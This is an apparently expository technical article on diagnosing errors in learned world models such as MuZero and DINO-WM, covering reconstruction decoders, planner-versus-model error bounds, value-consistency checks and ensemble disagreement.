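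$$L_d=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\ell^d\big(o_{t+k},\,d(z^k)\big),\qquad L_c=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^c\big(e^k,\,z^k\big)$$

Training then minimises a weighted sum:

$$L=L_{\text{MuZero}}+\lambda_d L_d+\lambda_c L_c$$

The search never uses the decoder. After training, one can discard it or use it to turn any node of the search tree into a picture.

Under MuZero's own loss, the encoder could store everything in the first half of the latent state while the dynamics function g stores everything in the second half. Scholz, Weber and colleagues (2021) give this extreme example in *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Internal State Representations through Self-Supervision*. Their consistency loss rules out such a split by penalising the squared difference between zᵏ and eᵏ. It treats eᵏ as a constant to discourage the encoder from collapsing.

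EfficientZero's version is less direct. Ye and colleagues adapted SimSiam, a method for learning image features without labels. It passes both latent states through a small network m, passes the unrolled one through another network n, and compares only the directions of the results:

$$\ell^c=-\cos\big(n(m(z^k)),\ \mathrm{sg}(m(e^k))\big)$$

Again, sg marks a target that this term does not adjust. Since m can discard parts of the latent state, zᵏ and eᵏ may still differ in those parts. Training with this loss could therefore leave the harmless tag from the earlier example in place.

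Neither SimSiam's loss nor reconstruction fixes the latent coordinates. If a map φ changes the coordinates, m and d can first undo φ, which leaves both losses unchanged. But reconstruction provides a reference outside the agent, because its target is a real frame and its error is measured in pixels. A consistency loss takes its target from the agent's own encoder. If the encoder drops the ball in Breakout, the unrolled and encoded states can still match perfectly, but the decoded picture will lack a ball.

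### A decoder that changes the agent and one that doesn't

The gradient of L_d passes through the decoder into g and the encoder, so both learn to keep the information needed to reconstruct the image. Replacing d(zᵏ) with d(sg(zᵏ)) stops the gradient at zᵏ, so the decoder becomes a probe that outputs an image without affecting the rest of the agent.

Ye and colleagues trained EfficientZero with and without its consistency loss, froze both versions, and fitted decoders to their latent states to see what the loss had changed. The decoders produced good pictures from encoded states in both versions, but they produced recognisable pictures from states unrolled one to five steps only in the version trained with the loss.

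Without the loss, the pictures may be unreadable because g lost the information or because it kept the information in a form that the decoder couldn't read. Ye and colleagues describe the problem as a shift between the two kinds of latent state, which fits the separate regions that de Vries and colleagues plotted. Fitting another decoder to unrolled states alone would help decide between the explanations, because good pictures would mean that the information was still there.

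### What the losses do to play

The consistency loss can greatly improve performance when data is scarce. EfficientZero averaged 194% of human performance over 26 Atari games after two hours of play. Without the consistency loss it averaged 88%, a larger drop than from removing either of its other two changes to MuZero. This experiment doesn't show how much the loss would help plain MuZero, because the other two changes remained in place.

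Popovici (2025), in *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, tested each loss separately with the same amount of play. With a weight of 2, the consistency loss raised the average score in Pong and Breakout but lowered it in Ms. Pacman. The reconstruction loss didn't improve the average score in any of the three games. In Pong, Popovici also tried six weights from 0.5 to 16, with ten training runs for each. The scores rose and fell irregularly as the weight increased, and the best weights for Pong didn't carry over to the other games.

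Implementation details can matter as much as the training losses. Popovici's unmodified MuZero averaged 7.4 points in Pong, while Ye and colleagues' version averaged −6.7, a difference of about a third of the possible range.

With more training, the effect of a reconstruction loss on the final score can disappear. Hamrick and colleagues added this loss in five environments: Minipacman, Sokoban, and the Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid control tasks. The agent started improving sooner in all of them except Humanoid, but final scores were mostly similar with and without the loss.

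The exception was an agent variant that Hamrick and colleagues call "Learn", tested on Acrobot. It used search to compute training targets for the policy but chose its actions from the policy head alone. Without reconstruction, it did no better than a random policy. With reconstruction, it began to earn reward. They conclude that the original model was "impoverished" and that its errors compounded, which the full agent's score had hidden.

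The rescue doesn't show whether the defect was in g or in the encoder. Acrobot rewards the agent only when the pendulum is nearly upright, so an agent that hasn't yet succeeded has almost nothing but zeros to predict. Reconstruction gives both networks something to learn in the meantime. Scholz and colleagues make this argument for their own losses, which they tested on two small tasks:

| Training loss | CartPole, 32 runs | LunarLander, 25 runs |
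|---|---|---|
| MuZero alone | 281 ± 162 | −35 ± 93 |
| With reconstruction | 376 ± 149 | 43 ± 133 |
| With consistency | 296 ± 175 | 32 ± 146 |
| With both | 411 ± 131 | 100 ± 124 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. If the runs are independent, reconstruction's gain is about 2.4 standard errors on each task, while the consistency loss made no clear difference on CartPole. Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the latent states had become more consistent. They also didn't test whether the loss kept predictions accurate beyond the ten steps unrolled in training, as they had hoped it would. Their scores therefore show that the losses can help, but not whether they do so by improving g.

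In vision-language agents, too, predicting latent dynamics seems to matter more than tying latent states to images. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) reports that removing the loss that anchors latent states to visual features consistently lowered performance, but removing the loss on predicted dynamics lowered it more.

### Five games through a decoder

Guei and colleagues provide the most detailed pictures of MuZero's latent states in a 2024 preprint, revised in 2025. For each of five games, they trained an agent with a decoder, unrolling g for five steps. The Go and Gomoku agents used a reconstruction loss weight of 1 and no consistency loss. The Atari agents needed a reconstruction loss weight of 25 and a consistency loss.

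The first experiment compared each agent with one trained without a decoder. Board-game scores are Elo ratings, with the decoder-free agent set to 1,000, and Atari scores are average returns.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 1088.74 | 1000 |
| Gomoku | 1048.96 | 1000 |
| Breakout | 358.90 | 383.17 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4528.70 | 3732.80 |
| Pong | 19.65 | 20.07 |

An advantage of 89 Elo points means winning about 62% of games. Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder doesn't significantly affect overall performance. However, the Atari agents without a decoder kept the consistency loss, so only the board-game rows compare the modified agent with plain MuZero.

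Encoded states mostly decoded well. The stones in Go were accurate, and the outlines in the Atari games generally matched the observations. But the ball was missing in Breakout, and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred. Positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer encountered, gave worse pictures in every game.

The researchers then decoded states after 1, 5, 10 and 20 unrolled steps. In the board games, the pictures stayed clear for a few steps but were blurred by step 20. The Atari pictures deteriorated faster, especially for small moving objects. When the researchers unrolled whole games from the first observation, the decoded path still followed the real one in Go and Gomoku. In Atari, it matched only when g restarted from a real observation five steps earlier.

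Guei and colleagues attribute the difference to visual complexity, but the actions may also explain part of it. In Gomoku, g receives the move as an input, which specifies exactly where the next stone goes, and most of the board stays the same. In Breakout, the action moves the paddle, and g must predict the ball's path without being given it. Comparing each prediction with a simple baseline, such as the old board plus the new stones, would show how much of the accuracy comes from the inputs.

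They also used the decoder to inspect a Gomoku search tree. Some nodes contained illegal moves, such as a stone on an occupied point, and others continued after one side had won. The decoder produced blurred boards for both kinds. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had won, yet the predicted value still favoured Black. These invalid nodes became more common near the end of a game and in larger searches.

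To check these values, Guei and colleagues unrolled 500 games from the first move to 100 steps past the end. The predicted values stayed close to the real result for about ten steps past the end. This is strong evidence because the predictions were compared with the actual winner rather than with another prediction. It also shows that a node can have a blurred picture and a correct value.

### Does planning correct the errors?

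Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model because its search averages many values. Suppose action i is really worth μ_i and the value from the search's t-th visit has an error δ_{i,t}. After n_i visits, the search's estimate is

$$\text{estimate}_i=\mu_i+\Delta_i,\qquad \Delta_i=\frac{\delta_{i,1}+\delta_{i,2}+\dots+\delta_{i,n_i}}{n_i}$$

The assumption is that individual errors tend to grow with depth, while the average error Δ_i tends to shrink as the search adds values. If Δ_i goes to zero, a known theorem about the search rule UCT implies that the search eventually settles on the best action.

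The conclusion follows only if the errors average out, and Guei and colleagues base that assumption on their measurements, not on a proof. Suppose action A is worth 0.6 and action B is worth 0.5. If errors are too high as often as they are too low, they cancel out in the averages, and the search picks A. But if the values below A are on average 0.2 too low, its estimate approaches 0.4, and more simulations make the search favor B more strongly. A still wins if both actions have the same bias. The choice changes only when bias lowers A's estimate relative to B's by more than the real difference between the actions.

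Errors without a bias may also fail to cancel if they resemble one another. For n errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ between each pair, the standard deviation of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If σ is 0.2 and the errors are independent, the average of 400 errors has a standard deviation of 0.01. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the average never falls below 0.1, however many values the search adds. Correlated errors are likely here because the values of neighbouring nodes are computed from the same latent state by the same networks.

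The measurements support the assumption only in some games. Guei and colleagues averaged the predicted values of 1, 15 or 30 consecutive positions and compared unrolled states with encoded ones. Averaging helped in Go, as described earlier, while in Gomoku the error levelled off at around 0.2. Averaging didn't help in Pong because the unrolled values were consistently too high or consistently too low.

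This test also can't detect an error that both kinds of state share, because it uses encoded values as the reference. It follows only the moves the agent played, whereas a search has to compare those with moves the agent didn't play.

The theorem is also about UCT, a search rule that, unlike MuZero's, has no policy prior. With a practical number of simulations, MuZero may hardly visit a good action whose prior is very low, so it has few values to average for that action.

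Guei and colleagues measured the effect of averaging only in Go, Gomoku and Pong, because g had learned those games comparatively well. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, which they left out of that test, searches of thousands of simulations lowered the score. The decline suggests that errors don't average out in those two games, but it has other possible causes. The agents had trained with only 18 simulations per move, and a much larger search reaches deeper states and gives the policy prior less influence.

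### From the modified agent to the original

Using these pictures to explain a failure of plain MuZero assumes that the original agent's latent states have the same faults. Similar scores are weak evidence for this. In Chaser, Anand and colleagues found that plain MuZero lost track of the player's character after five steps, and that adding the reconstruction loss restored the character to the decoded pictures. But both agents scored 0.24 on new levels, on a scale where 1 is the maximum listed for the game, even though their latent states differed visibly when decoded.

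This result also weakens the case that losing the character caused the low score. Two losses that compare latent states instead of pixels raised the score to 0.89. One trains g to predict the encoding of the future frame, and the other trains it to distinguish that encoding from those of other frames. A Q-learning agent with a five-step model but no search scored 0.68. Reconstruction evidently didn't fix whatever limited the score in Chaser. But in Climber it raised the score from 0.42 to 0.76, so a better model may well have helped there.

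A more serious problem is that the extra loss may repair the fault under study. Suppose a plain MuZero agent fails because g loses information about the ball after three steps. An engineer adds a reconstruction loss, retrains the agent, decodes the unrolled states, and finds the ball in every picture. The pictures are correct for the new agent, but they are not evidence that the old one kept track of the ball. Ye and colleagues' results show that this can happen, since their frozen decoders could read the unrolled states only when the agent was trained with the consistency loss. Guei and colleagues used the same kind of loss in all their main Atari agents.

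The loss can also create faults that the original model lacks. *TaskSense* (2026) notes that reconstruction can fill the latent state with visual content that doesn't matter for the task, which makes the agent less robust to distractions. In a small network, this content may displace something useful. Consistency losses can also pull predictions away from the correct value, as in the example based on Voelcker and colleagues' work. VPFlow's state-predictive version had much smaller latent errors than the standard version but a lower success rate.

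Neither loss guarantees an accurate model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that DreamerV3, which trains with reconstruction, can earn high rewards even when its unrolled latent states match the encoded ones poorly. They also tested a single TD-MPC2 agent, which has a consistency loss, on 30 tasks. Its reward did not correlate significantly with how well its unrolled and encoded states matched after 30 steps.

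### When the picture is wrong

A bad decoded image may come from an error in the decoder rather than in the latent state. Guei and colleagues' Breakout agent averaged 359 points, compared with about 30 for the human players in Ye and colleagues' table. An agent can't score that well without tracking the ball, so its latent states almost certainly contain the ball's position, even though the decoder failed to draw it.

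As with the missing character in Chaser, the usual loss may be the cause. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the ball covers four pixels of a 96×96 frame, a decoder that leaves it out raises the average squared error by at most 4/9,216, or about 0.0004. A slightly wrong shade across the background can raise it more. Anand and colleagues' penalty on the worst pixel is about 1 when the decoder leaves out a white ball on a black background.

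Uncertainty can also make an object fade. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of ten places that don't overlap, the picture with the lowest expected squared error shows it at a tenth of its brightness in each. The latent state may encode that the ball is in one of those ten places, but a person looking at the picture might see no ball. A probe that outputs a probability for each position would recover more of this information.

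A clear decoded picture can also mislead, because the decoder learns what frames of the game usually look like and can draw walls, bricks and score displays that the latent state hardly specifies. To test whether the latent state determines an object's position, one can decode the latent states for two simulator states that differ only in that position. If the object doesn't move in the decoded picture, its sharp outline is not evidence that g has tracked it.

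### Testing whether the diagnosis transfers

Comparing decisions is more informative than comparing scores. The original and modified agents can be given the same recorded positions and the same number of simulations, and their chosen moves, visit counts and values compared. The positions should include those where the original failed. Two original MuZero agents trained from different random starting weights will also disagree, so their rate of agreement is needed as a baseline. If the original and modified agents choose the same move in 80% of positions, a baseline of 82% would make that reassuring, but a baseline of 97% would not.

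Agents that make identical decisions can still have different latent states, so a useful further check is to vary the loss weight and see whether the suspected fault changes. If the predicted ball drifts by 2 pixels at a high weight, 5 at a medium weight and 9 at a low one, the original agent's error is probably larger still. If the drift stays the same, the diagnosis is more likely to apply to the original agent. Each weight needs several training runs, since Popovici's scores varied irregularly even when averaged over ten.

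Guei and colleagues trained agents with eight combinations of weights in both Go and Breakout. The scores showed no clear trend, ranging from 919 to 1,131 Elo in Go. The Breakout pictures, however, were mostly wrong at reconstruction weights of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more, and the consistency loss made them markedly clearer. So the settings that give readable pictures in Breakout are also the ones that interfere most with the original training. Go can be tested with less interference, because its pictures were clear even at a weight of 0.1, apart from a few misplaced stones.

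The most direct check is to fit a cut-off decoder to the unmodified agent. It should train on both encoded and unrolled states, with a loss that gives small objects enough weight. Suppose the question is whether g loses the ball:

| Original agent, encoded state | Original agent, unrolled state | Modified agent, unrolled state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball visible | Ball visible | Ball visible | Both agents keep the ball |
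| Ball visible | Ball missing | Ball visible | The extra loss repaired the original's unrolling, or made the ball easier to decode |
| Ball missing | Ball missing | Ball visible | The original's encoder dropped the ball, or stored it in a form the decoder can't read |
| Ball visible | Ball visible | Ball missing | The fault belongs to the modified agent or its decoder |

The ball should also be in the right place, which one can check against the simulator. A larger decoder, or one fitted only to unrolled states, can help distinguish lost information from information that is hard to decode. Guei and colleagues have released their trained agents with decoders, so others can inspect more positions without training new agents. Testing whether the results apply to plain MuZero still requires agents trained without either loss, preferably several for each game.

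## Tests that need no true latent state

Some tests leave the agent's networks unchanged, unlike an extra training loss, and don't require anyone to interpret a latent state. One kind changes the search, and another compares predictions that should agree with one another.

### Changing the planner

If a planner fails with a learned model, another planner might still succeed with the same model. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, use this to bound how many failures the model is responsible for. They call a failure a search error if another planner would avoid it with the same model, cost function and computing budget, and a model error if no such planner would. Write F(M, P) for the share of episodes in which planner P fails with model M. Model error is the lowest failure rate that any permitted planner can reach. For the original planner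 P₀ and any other permitted planner P₁, it follows that

$$\text{model error}\le F(M,P_1),\qquad \text{search error}\ge F(M,P_0)-F(M,P_1)$$

Nobody can try every planner, but each better one tightens both bounds, whatever the reason for its success.

Yin and colleagues applied this to DINO-WM, DDP-WM and JEPA-WMs, which predict the image features of future frames and plan towards a goal image. These models take actions in blocks of five, but their usual planner samples each action independently, so the actions in a block partly cancel out. If each action has a standard deviation of 1, the average over a block has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45, whereas the standard deviation of block averages in the PushT training data was 0.89. The planner therefore rarely sampled sustained movements as large as those in the data. The new planner samples one action per block and holds it for all five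 steps.

On Wall, a task of reaching a goal through a door, DINO-WM failed in 13 of 150 episodes with the original planner and in 2 with the new one. DDP-WM, which replaces DINO-WM's predictor (the network corresponding to g), failed in 11 episodes with the original planner. Changing only the planner therefore removed 11 of the 13 failures, while changing only the predictor removed 2. With the new planner, both models failed in 2 episodes, so the choice of predictor no longer affected the number of failures.

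Across three models and three tasks, a better planner reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore search errors, or at least 38% after allowing for chance at the 95% level. PushT accounts for 43 of the remaining failures. Some of these may also be search errors, which a still better planner would avoid.

A failure can count as a search error even when the model's predictions were wrong. Yin and colleagues also tried held actions with a planner that executes the single plan with the lowest predicted cost. On PushT, its successes fell from 52 to 34 out of 96. In the 24 tasks they examined closely, 35% of the five-step movements were outside the range of the training data. The median cost of the states the plans actually reached was 0.535, four times the predicted 0.132. The model's predictions for these plans were badly wrong, but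 another planner would avoid them, so the failures count as search errors.

### Labelling single failures

The bound applies to failure rates and doesn't explain any particular failure. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, label failures one at a time, using tasks with a known solution. They compare the model's predicted cost for this solution with the lowest predicted cost among the plans the planner tried. If the known solution's cost is lower, the planner would have selected it but never found it, which they call a search failure. Otherwise, the model ranked some other plan at least as high as one that works, which they call a scoring failure.

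| Task | Model | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, development tasks | DINO-WM | 20 | 17 |
| PushT, official test episodes | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT, official test episodes | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld (robot arm) | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |

On the PushT development tasks, Jia and colleagues also executed 900 of the planner's candidates in the simulator. Only 3 of the 20 failures had a candidate that succeeded, and they were the same 3 labelled as scoring failures. Ranking the same candidates better couldn't have made the other 17 succeed.

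In Metaworld, the opposite case, the model gave the known solutions a typical cost of 0.58, although their real cost was 0, and gave the planner's failing choices a cost of 0.32. To find out whether the cost function or the predictions were at fault, Jia and colleagues re-encoded the real outcomes. With these encodings, a randomly chosen success had a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. With predicted outcomes, this fell to 54%, close to chance. The cost function worked well on real outcomes, so the error came from the predictions.

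Quadrupling the search raised DINO-WM's successes on PushT from 62 to 70 of 96, but on Metaworld they went from 45 to 43 of 112. JEPA-WM fits this pattern less well. It gained 2 successes on PushT and 7 on Metaworld, though the Metaworld gain could be chance.

Jia and colleagues also tested the labels by deliberately damaging the predictor. They stored its weights at lower precision and left everything else on PushT unchanged. For DINO-WM, the share of failures labelled as scoring failures rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at six bits and 100% at three. For JEPA-WM, it fell from 33% to zero at six bits, then rose to 100% at three. The labels therefore respond to a damaged predictor, but not always when the damage is slight.

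A scoring failure is not necessarily a model error. When the planner on Metaworld started from retrieved demonstrations, DINO-WM's successes rose from 45 to 88 with the same model and cost. Yin and colleagues wouldn't allow this planner, because the demonstrations add knowledge that the model lacks. But the result shows that many of the 67 scoring failures could be avoided without changing the model.

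### What carries over to MuZero

In these studies, the cost function is a fixed formula for distance to the goal, and the planner has no learned parts. MuZero's search depends on its learned policy and value heads, which can be counted as part of either the planner or the model, and this choice changes the bound.

Suppose an agent fails on 40 of 100 Sokoban levels. With a new search rule but the same networks and number of simulations, it fails on 25. It fails on 90 when the search ignores the policy head, and on 20 when it skips search and always plays the policy head's most probable move.

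| What counts as the model | Best permitted planner | Model error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Every network except the policy head | Search without the policy head | 90% |
| Every network | The policy head's favourite move | 20% |
| Every network, with planners required to use unrolled predictions | The new search rule | 25% |

Yin and colleagues exclude planners that use a separately trained policy, which leads to the useless bound in the first row. Counting the policy head as part of the model gives a much lower bound, but the best planner then never uses the dynamics function g. If bad predictions from g led the search away from the policy head's good moves, the failures would then count as search errors, even though g caused them.

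The third row avoids this by comparing only planners that search with g. These planners can differ in how they explore, or in whether they average values or take the maximum. A planner that does worse than the original, as Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search did, gives no useful bound. In Atari games, which have scores instead of failed episodes, the best average score that any permitted planner reaches is a lower bound on the score achievable with the networks. In every version the bound covers all the networks together, so it can't separate an error in g from one in the encoder or the value head.

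Jia and colleagues' method carries over more directly. One can take a short sequence of moves known to solve a Sokoban level, unroll g along it, and add the predicted rewards to the value at the end. If this total is higher than the total for every sequence the search tried, the search missed a solution that the networks scored highest. The sequence has to be short because MuZero trains on only five unrolled steps. Jia and colleagues faced a similar restriction on Metaworld, where no plan within the planner's horizon can reach the official goals.

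A learned network may still cause the search to miss a solution. If the policy head gives the right move a probability of 0.001, that probability adds less than 0.01 to the move's search score even after 50 simulations. MuZero's search gives untried moves a Q of 0, so it will probably never try this one. The error would be labeled a search failure, but the remedy would be to retrain the policy head.

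### Checking the model against itself

Predicted rewards plus a final value also provide a test that needs neither a second planner nor a known solution. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compute this sum at several depths. The k-step model-predicted value adds k predicted rewards to the value read at step k:

$$\hat v^{(k)}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{i-1}r^{i}+\gamma^{k}v^{k}$$

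At k = 0 this is the value head's estimate for the encoded state. As k grows, the estimate depends more on predicted rewards and less on the value head.

If the model and the values are correct, the estimate is the same for every k, because each extra step applies the Bellman update to the value at the end, and that update leaves the true values unchanged. The earlier model that always predicts D also passes, because with A worth 4.5 and D worth 5, the estimates for k = 0 and k = 1 are both 4.5. The test therefore doesn't penalise a model for predicting an impossible state with the right value. Changing the latent coordinates doesn't affect the result either.

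The estimates agree only on average over the actions of the policy being evaluated. If one imagined sequence contains a blunder that loses 3 points, the later estimates should drop by 3 even in a perfect model. The test must therefore average over several sequences or use a deterministic policy. Filos and colleagues found that a single sampled sequence was enough for their purpose.

They tested the signal with Muesli, an agent that has a MuZero-style model but acts directly from a policy network. They trained it for 100 million frames on five games with automatically generated levels, varying the number of training levels and doing three runs for each setting. They unrolled the model for five steps and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the five estimates. On training levels, disagreement was low however many levels the agent had seen. On new levels it was higher, but it fell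 as the number of training levels rose, while the agent's scores on the new levels improved.

The signal may be weaker in an unmodified agent, because Filos and colleagues added fixed random networks to Muesli's reward and value heads to encourage disagreement in unfamiliar states.

They also used disagreement to guide exploration. In a walking task, they set every reward below a threshold to zero, so that an agent had to explore to find any reward. The maximum score was 1,000, and each figure is an average of three runs:

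| Agent | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 570 | 80 |
| Dreamer, planning with the average of the estimates | 690 | 210 |
| The same, with a bonus for disagreement | 1,000 | 330 |

The bonus helped, which suggests that the estimates disagree most where the agent has something to learn. An ensemble of five separate value functions did about as well, with 980 and 280, but it requires training extra networks.

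Disagreement between the estimates doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose that, without discounting, the estimate is 10 at k = 0 and 8 at every later k. The value head may overrate the encoded state by 2, the first predicted reward may be 2 too low, or the dynamics function may have produced a state that really is worth 2 less than it should be. The pattern narrows the problem down to the first imagined step, but not to a single network. Filos and colleagues therefore conclude only that the model, the value function or both must be inaccurate.

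### Consistent and wrong

Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than disagreement. Suppose the discount is 0.9, the model predicts a reward of 1 at every step, and the value head always outputs 10. If the environment really pays 0.5 per step, then

$$\text{Model:}\quad 10 \;=\; 1+0.9\times 10 \;=\; 1+0.9+0.81\times 10$$

$$\text{Environment:}\quad 5 \;=\; 0.5+0.9\times 5 \;=\; 0.5+0.45+0.81\times 5$$

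The model's estimates agree at every depth, but all are twice the true value. Comparing a single predicted reward with the simulator's reward would reveal the error.

Some training methods make such cases more likely. An agent can use the disagreement between its estimates as an extra loss and adjust its model and value function until they agree on imagined data. With suitable choices, this self-consistency training improves both value estimates and play. But it also weakens the test, because the loss can fall without any prediction becoming more accurate. If the estimate is a correct 10 at k = 0 and a wrong 8 at k = 1, training may move both to 9, which removes the disagreement but makes the correct estimate worse. Filos and colleagues point out that training on real data guards against solutions that are consistent but useless, such as predicting zero for every reward and value.

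They also note that Dreamer learns its values only from imagined sequences, so its training already pushes the value function to agree with the model. Agreement in Dreamer is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. MuZero's value targets for Atari include the search's own estimate, which creates some pressure towards agreement, but its targets for Go don't include that estimate. The consistency test should therefore be more informative for Go than for Atari.

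### Disagreement between several networks

Researchers more often use an ensemble to look for unreliable predictions. An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and differ where they have to extrapolate.

An ensemble for MuZero could consist of several dynamics functions trained on the outputs of one frozen encoder. Separately trained agents would have different latent coordinates, so only their predicted rewards, values and policies would be comparable. A shared encoder avoids this problem, but the ensemble can miss errors caused by information the encoder drops, because every dynamics function lacks that information. For the two landers that differ only in sideways speed, all the networks may predict a value of 5, which is wrong for both.

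Vakalis tested whether five PreJEPA predictors, which share the same pretrained image features, disagree more when their error is larger. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 for situations and actions typical of a trained policy, but only 0.027 for random behaviour. A follow-up experiment varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from the training data. Disagreement within an ensemble may therefore be a poor indicator of error in the situations where a planner is most likely to go wrong.

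One possible fix is to combine disagreement with a measure of how far a latent state is from the training data. This slightly improved the ranking of errors for PreJEPA. Vakalis then froze the formula and applied it to other models:

| Model | Disagreement alone | Combined with distance from training data |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 |

The combination did slightly worse for both models. Disagreement alone still ranked their errors fairly well, even though these tests included situations and actions away from the training data. The near-zero correlation for PreJEPA therefore doesn't hold in general, so one has to check the signal for each kind of model.

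Even if disagreement is reliable for one step, it can fail over a longer unroll. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (*Biased Dreams*, 2026) trained Dreamer-style models on four simulated control tasks, with five runs per task. They added a decoder that reads body positions from the latent state, and trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state. They then unrolled each model for 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar starting states and ran the same actions in the simulator.

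The physical error grew with depth from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement stayed low throughout when starting from familiar states. From unfamiliar states, it started high but soon fell to the same low level, while the predicted body positions moved further from the real ones. The imagined sequences also overestimated reward on average.

Berger and colleagues suggest that the dynamics pull imagined states back towards well-known regions of the latent space, where the ensemble's members agree. For example, an imagined robot that is about to fall might drift back into a normal running stride while the real one falls. Every further imagined step would look familiar and earn a high reward. The consistency test would also miss this error, since rewards and values tend to agree in familiar regions.

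The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the growing error. It comes from two-dimensional plots of the best run for each task, and Berger and colleagues describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding. Vakalis found that PreJEPA's predictions also moved towards the training data, but did not find the full pattern the explanation predicts. Neither paper tested MuZero, whose dynamics function has no loss that pulls unrolled states towards encoded ones.

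One can test whether disagreement is a useful warning for a particular MuZero agent by comparing it with the return error in the simulator. This comparison should be made separately at each depth, because both quantities may grow as the model unrolls. Pooling all depths could then produce a high correlation even if disagreement did not help identify which predictions five steps ahead were wrong.
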